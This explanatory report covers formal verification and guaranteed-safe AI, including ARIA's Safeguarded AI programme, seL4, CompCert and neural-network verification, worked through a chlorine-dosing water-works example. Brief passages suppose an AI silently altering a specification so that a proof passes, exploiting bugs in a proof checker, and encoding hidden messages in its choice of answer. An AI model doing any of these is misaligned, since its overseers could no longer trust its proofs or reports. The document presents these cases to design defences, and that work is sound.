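| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people can test against their own models | An AI system that proposes equations for the tank |
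| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | The tank equation, with evidence for the range of k |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | A range for k derived from physics and chemistry |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than 0.105 mg per litre" |

With a Level 1 simulator, auditors can do little except compare its predictions with events, which has the same problems as testing. At Level 2, they can also check whether the AI system gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. If it gave almost no weight to the standard equations for chlorine decay, experts would have good reason to reject it. But passing this check provides little assurance about hazards that the literature doesn't cover.

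Level 3 seems the most practical target for a waterworks, since engineers can audit the tank equation and the records behind k. Level 4 would take an enormous amount of computation. Researchers could reduce the computation by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even with a perfect model of physics, predicting whether a substance is toxic would also require observed facts about human cells.

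Level 5 provides the most certainty, but few useful claims about outcomes are true in every possible world. A developer can combine levels, for instance by using a rigorous model for the sensors and a weaker one for the people who use the system. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA aimed at Levels 2 to 4.

### Writing the specification

The ranking of safety specifications runs from Level 0 to Level 7. At Level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions, and at Level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language. The 4 mg limit belongs to Level 3, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Engineers routinely write such rules for robots, drones and medical devices.

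Level 4 specifications have a logical structure but use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define, such as whether someone is injured. At Level 5, an AI system writes the specification from parts that people have audited. Level 6 covers comprehensive safety properties written by hand, and a Level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context. An AI system that runs a water works does not need a Level 7 specification, but one that could do almost anything would need a much broader specification than a limit on chlorine.

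Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be completely satisfied, unlike the rewards that developers often use to train AI systems. If a system is rewarded for making water as pure as possible, it can always gain by doing more, even if that means taking extreme measures. If the specification instead sets limits on chlorine, the system has no reason to keep adjusting the level once it is within them.

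Specifications can also contain claims about time and probability, for example that the chlorine will stay below 4 mg until the next inspection with a probability of at least 0.99999. They are often easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, it is very difficult to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian in every picture, but fairly easy to define "the car does not hit anyone".

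AI systems could help people choose between specifications by finding cases that one allows and another forbids. One version of the chlorine rule might forbid ten minutes at 4.1 mg after a broken main, while another might allow it. Seeing that case would help the operators decide which rule they want.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The proof of the 2.1 mg ceiling gives a yes-or-no guarantee that no behaviour in the model exceeds the limit. When the model includes random events, a verifier can often prove a bound on the probability of harm instead.

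Suppose a less predictable tank contains 2 mg of chlorine per litre. Each hour, whatever happened before, the level has at most a 1 in 11 chance of rising by 0.25 mg, and otherwise falls by at least 0.25 mg. The plant's operators want to limit the probability that the level reaches 4 mg before it drops to 1 mg.

Assign the number 1 to a level of 4 mg, and divide by ten for every 0.25 mg below that. Since 2 mg is eight steps below 4 mg, the number starts at 10⁻⁸. A rise multiplies it by 10 and a fall divides it by at least 10, so the average multiplier is at most

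1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 1/10 = 1.

The number therefore doesn't grow on average, so Ville's inequality implies that the probability of it ever reaching 1 is at most 10⁻⁸. Bengio's theorem on cautious risk scores is based on the same inequality.

Anyone can check this argument with one line of arithmetic, whereas a test would need about 300 million trials without a failure to support the same bound. The premise is harder to check. The plant can easily measure how often the level rises on average, but the limit of 1 in 11 has to hold at every level and after any sequence of earlier rises. A blocked outlet that caused eight rises in a row would violate that limit.

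A supermartingale is a quantity that doesn't grow on average, and Dalrymple's plan lists certificates based on supermartingales among those that AI systems could use. Suitable formulas are hard to find by hand for complicated systems, so Ammann's plan proposes training neural networks to find them.

The weakest kind of guarantee is an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. A program that samples possible sequences of events at the plant might estimate the risk at 10⁻⁹ on Monday, then find a rare combination of faults and raise the estimate to 10⁻⁶ on Friday.

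The levels for verifiers reflect this difference:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and randomised templates |
| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures, at Level 5 with access to the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever, with Level 7 searching the most worrying areas first |
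| 8 | As Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a given time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | As Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A Level 8 verifier can stop early and still give a useful upper bound on the risk. If it has shown that the system is safe in situations with a combined probability of 99.9999%, the risk is at most one in a million, even if the system is unsafe in all the remaining situations.

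Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees require a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10. ARIA's original plan also allowed Level 7.

The proof of the 2.1 mg ceiling is short enough for Level 10. Longer proofs don't have to be readable, because a few hundred lines of code written by people can check them. Finding proofs has traditionally required scarce experts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system that interacts only with a proof checker and learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world.

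### Provably compliant hardware

A proof about a computer program assumes that the machine runs the program correctly, but attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro addressed this problem in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). The 2024 paper, to which both men also contributed, grouped this proposal with several other earlier ones under the name guaranteed safe AI.

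Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with simple devices, such as sensors, memory chips and processors. Each device would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these provably compliant devices into larger systems, and verifying a larger system would include verifying its parts.

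At the water works, a compliant pump would come with a proof that it can't add more than 0.105 mg per litre in an hour. A compliant sensor would sign its readings with a secret key and erase the key if anyone opened the case. An intruder could still break the sensor, but could not use its key to sign false readings.

Tegmark and Omohundro's other examples include DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places, stop after a set time or can be switched off remotely. These properties are much easier to specify than "causes no harm". Tegmark and Omohundro also propose replacing neural networks with ordinary software, which an AI system could write from scratch or extract from a trained network. That would make the controller easier to verify, although it isn't clear how much of a large language model's ability could survive the change.

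### Monitoring the assumptions

The proof of the 2.1 mg ceiling gives no warning if k falls below 0.05, so the plant needs a runtime monitor. The monitor can calculate k from readings the plant already collects. If the level rises from 2.00 to 2.04 mg in an hour when the pump added 0.10 mg, the tank lost 0.06 mg, and k was only 0.03.

At that point the premise has failed, but the level in the water is still far below the 4 mg limit. Even if k then fell to 0.02 and the AI system always chose the largest dose, the level would take 47 hours to pass the limit. This leaves time to check the sensor, which matters because an error of just 0.04 mg could make a true k of 0.05 look like 0.03.

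Dalrymple's plan recommends checking assumptions in this way even after researchers have verified the controller. It also suggests running a fast verifier alongside the controller to check each situation as it arises, instead of proving in advance that every possible situation is safe. Developers can also use the verifier during training, by removing the actions it would reject and adding the failures it finds to the training data.

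### Switching to a backup controller

In the simplex design, a complex main controller normally runs the plant. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Ammann's plan describes the same arrangement for physical systems.

The simplex design lets the water works use a stronger pump, which would be useful after a storm. Suppose the new pump can add up to 0.5 mg per litre in an hour. Without the backup controller, the proved ceiling would rise to 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 mg. The backup always adds 0.06 mg. If k is at least 0.05, this lowers any level above 1.2 mg and never pushes a lower level above 1.2 mg. It can therefore take over safely whenever the tank is at or below 4 mg.

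The monitor therefore approves a dose only if

0.95 × current + dose ≤ 4.

When the tank is at 3.9 mg, the AI system can add up to 0.295 mg. If it proposes 0.5 mg, the backup takes over. The proof covers the tank, the monitor and the backup, and doesn't need to cover the AI system.

The monitor must also allow for errors and delays. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 mg, a reading of 3.9 mg might mean 4.0 mg, and the largest permitted dose falls to 0.2 mg. If the plant takes an extra hour to switch controllers, the monitor has to check that the water will stay safe during that hour too.

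A system can have several backups. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, the backups have smaller specifications and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Engineers may be unable to prove that a car can drive normally in thick fog but still be able to prove that it can stop safely.

### Short guarantees that can be renewed

A premise that is too weak for a permanent guarantee may still support a short one. Suppose k can fall to 0.02 and the plant uses the original pump, so that the permanent ceiling is 5.25 mg. The level can approach that ceiling only slowly. If it starts a day at 3.2 mg, then after 24 hours it is at most

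5.25 − (5.25 − 3.2) × 0.98²⁴ ≈ 3.99 mg.

The plant could issue a one-day certificate on any morning when the level is at or below 3.2 mg. On other mornings, the backup would run until the level fell to 3.2 mg. Even with k at 0.02, the level falls under the backup's dose of 0.06 mg whenever it is above 3 mg, so the AI system would eventually run again.

This routine keeps the water below 4 mg as long as k stays at or above 0.02, even though each certificate lasts at most a day. Each renewal is also a chance to check whether k is still in the assumed range.

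### What Safeguarded AI set out to build

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million to develop these ideas. Its original plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would create a common language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to check the proofs. A machine-learning team would adapt leading AI models to help write world models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers. Application teams would then test the results in fields such as electricity supply and clinical trials.

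By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted at least one demonstration in which an AI system with a quantitative guarantee outperformed existing operations, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped that this would also make international cooperation more likely. In his simplified model, rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees if the research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems provided more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value along the way.

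ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which together were meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads one on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads another that develops supermartingale certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the theory projects as closed and at least eleven as active.

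Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for the software, with three to six teams expected to receive funding. The applications included SAGEflex, which the University of Oxford (2025) describes as a project to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

### How the programme changed

The machine-learning part ended before its main phase began. ARIA paid up to five teams to develop proposals for three and a half months, then invited applications for a single £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. General AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to appear without a specialised team. ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million to the toolkit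 for modelling and proof.

In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second round of physical applications, although existing projects could run to their scheduled end. It said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. The programme now focuses its demonstrations on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, succeeded him as director.

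The new focus should produce results sooner, because a proof about software needs a much smaller world model than a proof about a power grid, and formal methods already have a record of success with software. But it also puts off the hardest test of the original idea, which was whether AI systems could help people model the physical world accurately enough to support a guarantee.

The planned toolkit would let many AI agents work on proofs at once and store a theorem only after checking its proof. Ammann expects people to spend more time on the specifications and assumptions, because a proof checker can't confirm those. The programme therefore also funds tools that would help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

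The results ARIA highlights from its application work are still preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. HASH has also contributed Petrinaut to ARIA's toolkit, an editor and simulator it built for diagrams of processes in which many things happen at once. The company is continuing its own research on using AI to build world models, which it says the 2026 plan has stepped back from.

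None of this work has yet produced a physical plant run by an AI system with a proved limit on harm. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann's plan leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications before then.

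## What has formal verification proved so far?

Formal verification has worked well for ordinary software, most famously for an operating-system kernel and a compiler. The neural networks verified so far are far smaller than today's leading AI models, and the properties proved about them are mostly simpler.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and stops programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is a very small kernel, and its developers completed their first proof about its C code in 2009. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to every event, such as a program asking for memory. They then proved that the specification allows everything the C code can do.

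The model places no limits on what other programs may do, so the proof also covers faulty and malicious ones. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that extend the result to the machine code and to the rules on which program may access what. The seL4 project acknowledges that not every property has been proved for every type of computer.

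At the water works, the AI controller and the monitor that checks its doses could run as separate programs on one computer. With the right settings, seL4 would prevent the controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. seL4's proof does not show that 4 mg is the right limit or that the chlorine sensor is accurate.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. On ARM processors, the proof takes for granted about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, and it leaves out the 1,200 or so lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works as the model predicts and that no attached device writes over the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak ignores timing, so one program might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes. An engineer can check a list like this item by item, which is much easier than checking thousands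 of lines of code.

The proof took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, it took 200,000 lines of proof to verify 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. The developers estimated that another similar project would take eight person-years, about twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel without a proof. Changes can also require substantial proof work, as with one set of new features, including interrupts, that took up to two extra person-years.

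That effort uncovered 144 defects in the C code that earlier use had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed only 16 before the team began verifying the code in earnest.

### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates source code, such as C, into machine instructions, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct program faulty. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that rules out most such mistakes. The proof shows that if CompCert produces code without reporting an error, that code's observable behaviour is one that the source program allows.

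CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains that observable behaviour includes a program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, but not its running time or memory use. A controller that must react within a tenth of a second therefore needs separate evidence of its speed. For observable behaviour, the theorem carries proofs about the source code over to the compiled program. For example, if engineers have proved that a controller's source code never requests more than 0.105 mg of chlorine per litre, the compiled code won't either.

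The proof has 13 parts, one for each stage of compilation. It covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimisations, but excludes some early processing of the source code and the final steps that turn assembly code into a complete program. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, put the effort at 50,000 lines of Coq, a proof language, and four person-years. By 2018, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, it had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years.

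*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a commercial nuclear safety system whose toolchain now includes CompCert. Engineers at nuclear plants draw the logic for functions such as emergency shutdown as a diagram of ready-made blocks. One program converts the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram and runs them in a permitted order. CompCert then compiles the C. These steps protect the design from translation errors, but people still have to decide whether the diagram describes the right conditions for shutting down the reactor.

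Berard and Kreckel also improved how the CompCert compiler copies blocks of data. The copying was inefficient, and the code that turned each copy into machine instructions was outside the proof. They replaced that code with a proved version and added an optimiser that combines neighbouring copies. The proof does not depend on the optimiser being correct, because a proved checker examines every change it produces. The new design should make compiled programs faster and reduce the amount of unproved code.

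### What testers found in verified software

Outsiders have looked hard for faults in verified software. Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared different compilers' results. According to CompCert, they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point.

Testing found faults in the CompCert compiler, but not in the proved translation steps. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in the unverified early stages. In one, the compiler incorrectly handled a comparison between a negative number and a positive one. Another problem occurred because the mathematical description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. CompCert generated an instruction with a number that was too large, but the next tool in the chain rejected it. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover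 more of the early stages. Testing the improved version for about six years of processor time revealed no wrong code.

Later faults followed the same pattern. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that CompCert printed one rarely used instruction incorrectly, and that the formal description of two others omitted that they overwrite temporary storage. A logically valid proof can still lead to a wrong program if it relies on a wrong description of an instruction.

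The tools that check proofs also have bugs. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an AI system searching for any proof the checker will accept might find one that does.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. They spent more than eight months searching and found 16 bugs:

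| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, a tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found |

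The last row is impressive because mature unverified systems have many faults in their protocols. But the other faults could be just as serious for users. One let a client hide extra commands inside a request, and the server then returned wrong answers. In another, the network delivered an old update twice, and the second delivery overwrote newer data.

A similar fault at the water works could make the verified monitor approve an unsafe dose. Suppose the tank is at 3.9 mg, but the monitor receives an old reading of 2.0 mg again. It would approve a dose of 0.5 mg, because 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.4. The real level could then reach 0.95 × 3.9 + 0.5 ≈ 4.2 mg, giving the town an overdose even though the monitor's arithmetic was correct.

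The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines per system. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study didn't cover faults in operating systems or hardware. Engineers can still use the results to help decide where to concentrate their testing after a proof is complete.

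### How to verify a neural network

People verifying an operating-system kernel can use the programmers' reasons for writing each line. A neural network is a large set of learned numbers with no such reasons behind them, so a verifier instead tries to show that every input in a permitted set leads to an acceptable output.

Suppose a tiny network doses the chlorine. Its input, x, is the shortfall from the target level, between 0 and 1 mg per litre. It has two neurons, each of which outputs its result if that is positive and zero otherwise:

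a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5).

The dose is a − b. We want to prove that it never exceeds 0.6 mg.

The quickest method passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Because x is between 0 and 1, a must be between 0 and 1 and b must be between 0 and 0.5. The largest value of a minus the smallest value of b is 1, so this method proves only that the dose is at most 1 mg. The bound is sound but too loose, because a can be 1 only when b is 0.5.

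A more precise method splits the problem at the point where the second neuron switches on:

- If x is at most 0.5, then b is 0 and the dose is x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is above 0.5, the dose is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5.

The dose therefore never exceeds 0.5 mg, which proves the claim.

An early landmark was Reluplex, an algorithm published in 2017, which proved properties of experimental neural networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 neurons that could switch on or off, and each such neuron may double the number of cases to check. Checking every combination separately could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so practical verifiers must rule out large groups of cases together.

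Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, distinguish between complete and incomplete methods. A complete method can settle whether a property holds, and often produces a counterexample if it doesn't, but it may take too long. An incomplete method uses looser bounds to handle larger networks, but it may fail to prove a property that is true. Analysis times range from seconds to days.

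Networks in the field's main competition, VNN-COMP, have between a few hundred and a few million parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions, about 100,000 times as many as even the largest competition networks. Much of the research also deals with simpler designs than the transformers behind language models.

Choosing which property to prove is another obstacle. For an image classifier, a common goal is to prove that small changes to a picture won't change the answer, but such a proof doesn't show that the original answer was right. For a language model, it is much harder to state formally which texts are acceptable. Dolcetti and colleagues also point out that most work verifies the model alone, even though a real system includes data processing and connections to other software.

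Developers have to verify a network again whenever it changes, although they may be able to reuse some earlier work. They can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes the networks less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of network size by using only the network's outputs. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a small change to the input can't change it.

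Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Changing the input by a total distance r can reduce this probability to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer remains the most common as long as this value is above one half, which means that r must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

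For example, a network might classify a valve as open or not from a greyscale picture, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. If it outputs "open" for all of 1,000 noisy copies made with σ = 0.5, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. The answer is then safe against any change smaller than about 1.23. This covers turning one pixel from black to white (a change of 1) but not two pixels (a change of √2, or about 1.41).

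More computing increases the safe distance only slowly. With 100,000 copies, all judged "open", the distance rises from 1.23 to about 1.91. Adding more noise can also increase it, but with too much noise the network can't recognise the valve.

This method works on much larger networks than exact verification does because it uses only their outputs, but its guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to a single run of the original network. The guarantee also covers only a narrow kind of change. A scratch on the lens could alter far more than two pixels, and adding numerical noise to a text doesn't correspond to rewriting a sentence. Guarantees based on other kinds of noise can cover some changes of wording, but they don't show that following the model's advice is safe.

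### Using interpretability to shorten proofs

Researchers are also trying to shorten proofs with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works in place of many separate checks.

Suppose a small network must pick the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. We could prove how accurate it is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. But if we know that it finds the answer by giving more attention to larger numbers, we may only need to check how it treats each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, then account for anything else that affects its answer.

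The difficult part of proving a network's accuracy is allowing for the many small effects in its calculations that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these effects combine in the worst possible way. In a large network, these allowances can add up until the proved accuracy is close to zero, even if the network is almost always right. Researchers have obtained useful bounds for small transformers on simple tasks. Doing the same for a leading language model would require a much more complete explanation of its behaviour than anyone has.

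Another option, suggested by Tegmark and Omohundro, is to extract ordinary code from a trained network. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, compares this to a physicist who could usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not how she recognises her mother. Extraction therefore seems more promising for a chlorine controller than for a system that interprets photographs or conversations.

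### Finding a proof and choosing what to prove

AI makes proofs easier to find. Language models can write proofs in the formal languages that checkers accept, and they can try again when a checker rejects an attempt. The same approach works for parts of a proof. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest using AI models to propose invariants, properties that stay true at every step, and formal tools to check them.

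At the water works, an AI system might guess that the chlorine never exceeds 2.0 mg with the original pump. The checker would calculate 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.105 = 2.005 and reject the guess. If the system then tried 2.1, the checker would accept it. A bad guess wastes a little computing time but can't produce a false theorem.

AI could save much of the work of formal verification. The seL4 team spent about four person-months writing the abstract specification and 11 person-years on the proof specific to the kernel, or 33 times as much work. If AI could do all the proof work, the four person-months of specification would become the main human effort.

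People would also lose a way to find design problems if they no longer did the proofs themselves. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one below it, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. An AI system that changed a specification until the proof succeeded, without reporting the changes, could hide such problems from the engineers.

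A proof checker can't verify that the assumptions are true or that the theorem is worth proving. Suppose a proof assumes that the tank loses at least 5% of its chlorine every hour, and an AI system adds the assumption that it loses at most 4%. No tank could satisfy both, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The checker would accept a proof that the chlorine never exceeds 4 mg, or that it is always zero. Engineers can catch this mistake by looking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions. A false assumption that is consistent with the others is harder to find, because someone has to compare it with the real plant.

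### What these methods can assure for frontier AI

The *Singapore Consensus* describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but concludes that neither it nor other quantitative methods can yet give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries took part in the conference behind the paper, so this is not just the view of sceptics. As of July 2026, these quantitative methods were still neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

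According to the document, formal verification is more promising outside the model, for the code it writes, the software that connects it to tools, and the measures that contain it. These are ordinary programs, so engineers can verify them with methods like those used for seL4 and CompCert. They might prove, for example, that an AI agent can open network connections only through a gatekeeper. The proof would hold however the agent behaved, but the gatekeeper would still have to judge whether each outgoing message could hurt someone.

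## Why is a proof about a model hard to turn into a guarantee about the world?

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert concern programs, and people wrote all the rules that programs follow, which isn't true of viruses, weather or human behaviour. Critics have raised half a dozen objections to the claim that proofs could protect us from dangerous AI systems, and supporters have answered most of them. Some of the answers are good, but others defend a weaker claim than the one critics attacked.

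### Proofs are about symbols

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that faults in the lander's software would not make the lander fail. The proof did not cover the physical descent or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

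A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes between the properties we want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers listed the possible threats and examined each one directly.

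Nobody can calculate the behaviour of a waterworks from the equations for its particles, even if, as some supporters argue, physics already provides complete rules for everyday matter. Engineers use simpler models for fluids, metals and circuits, and rely on measurements to connect these models to reality.

A proof is still worth having when its premises are easier to check than its conclusion. It is hard to tell by inspection whether an AI system will ever overdose the water. The proof about the tank replaced that question with three easier ones: how much the pump can add, how much chlorine the tank loses and how much it held at the start. A proof that a spacecraft will land safely would need premises about the atmosphere, the ground and every important part of the spacecraft, so it would help much less.

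### The DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser makes DNA to order, and someone could use one to help make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

That version of the task is far beyond current science. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much simulated cell time, before allowing for human cells' greater complexity and their interactions.

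But a proof that a machine can't make the sequences on a list doesn't need a simulated body. At least four different claims are involved in this argument:

| Claim | What the proof needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes no sequence on a forbidden list | A program that compares sequences, and hardware that nobody can bypass | Dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The same | Whether the people who approved the list were right |
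| A virus with this sequence can't enter human cells | A sound model of how the virus's proteins interact with the surface of human cells | Harm by other routes, such as damage to crops |
| The machine makes nothing harmful | A model of human bodies, other living things and what customers do with the product | Any harm that the definition omits |

Critics mostly attack the last claim, while supporters mostly defend the others. Some supporters say they have in mind an approved list that a biosafety board would draw up. The machine would need no knowledge of biology, because the board would already have made the biological judgements. This seems feasible, although researchers would have to wait for approval before making anything new.

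The papers are partly responsible for the critics' confusion. *Provably Safe Systems* also says that people who want to be sure their AI system never invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably meet that requirement, but no list of known sequences can define everything that might count as a bioweapon. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss keeping the risk of harmful applications of a sequence below a cautious limit, which is also much closer to proving that a system never invents bioweapons than to checking sequences against a list.

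The claim about cell entry is a compromise. A verifier would check whether any of the virus's proteins could work with a protein on the surface of a human cell to let the virus in, rather than predict an illness. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that error is acceptable for a safety check. However, checking pairs would not be sound if two viral proteins could let the virus in only by acting together. Covering those cases would add about 1.3 million combinations, and the model would also have to allow for differences between people.

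A guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, although critics tend to assume it means zero risk. A limit of 1% per order would be useless, since it would allow 100 dangerous products in 10,000 orders. One in a billion would be extremely useful, but that limit would have to hold for the worst customer, because an attacker chooses what to order. A model good enough to support it may be almost as hard to build as one that supports a proof of zero risk.

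### How vague can a sound model be?

The main reply to objections about modelling is that a model can be vague as long as it allows everything the real system can do. Such a model is called sound, and soundness was enough in the tank example.

People are harder to model this way because they can do so many things. Suppose an operator at the water works can also add chlorine by hand. When the tank is at 4 mg per litre, it loses at least 5%, or 0.2 mg, in an hour, so the level is guaranteed to stay within the limit only if the AI system and the operator together add no more than 0.2 mg. If, in the model, the operator can add up to 0.1 mg, the AI system can also add up to 0.1 mg. If the operator can add 0.25 mg every hour, the level could reach almost 5 mg even if the AI system added nothing. The model would still be sound, but nobody could use it to prove that any controller keeps the water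 safe.

The plant can solve this problem by locking up the chlorine and providing a hand pump that adds at most 0.1 mg an hour. This doesn't require studying the operator's mind. A sound model of people is most useful when equipment limits what anyone could do, whatever they intend.

A sound model of the millions of people a chatbot advises must include everything any of them might do after reading a message. Some of them might do almost anything, so the model must include a possible harmful outcome after every message, even "good morning". If the specification forbids messages that might precede harm, the chatbot can't say anything. If it forbids only messages whose worst outcome is worse than that of silence, every message passes, because a reader might also do almost anything after silence. In both cases, the verifier can't distinguish dangerous messages from harmless ones.

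Driving poses a milder version of the problem. If a model lets other drivers do anything their cars can do, almost every journey in it could end in a crash. Engineers can make the model useful by estimating how often drivers swerve or brake suddenly. But then the guarantee depends on statistics about drivers, who may behave differently next year.

Developers could also restrict what the AI system can communicate. They could require it to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system could then only give that answer or withhold it, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the choice between them could carry a hidden message of up to ten bits. Requiring a unique answer makes hidden messages much harder to send, but the correct answer could still be harmful.

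A model can also be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. The approximation was good enough for playing against people, but nobody had proved a limit on its error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle it can no longer see, predicts a clear path and hits the obstacle. They also note that a model can keep all the information it needs to predict rewards but lose a fact that distinguishes a safe action from an unsafe one.

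Supporters now generally accept that safe chatbots are a poor application for these methods, and prefer tasks such as managing power grids or supply chains. Critics fairly complain that supporters cite powerful general AI to show the work is urgent, but narrow, well-understood systems to show it is feasible. A proof about a power grid would be valuable if it reduced the damage a hostile AI system could do to the grid, but the AI could still cause harm elsewhere.

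### Unknown starting conditions

A prediction also needs a description of the world's initial state. A map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. If a guarantee required a complete description of everyone it might affect, nobody could produce that description.

Many guarantees need much less information. The proof about the tank required only that the chlorine started at or below 1.2 mg per litre. If the engineers got the starting level slightly wrong, the effect of that error would shrink by at least 5% an hour, leaving less than 1% of it after 90 hours.

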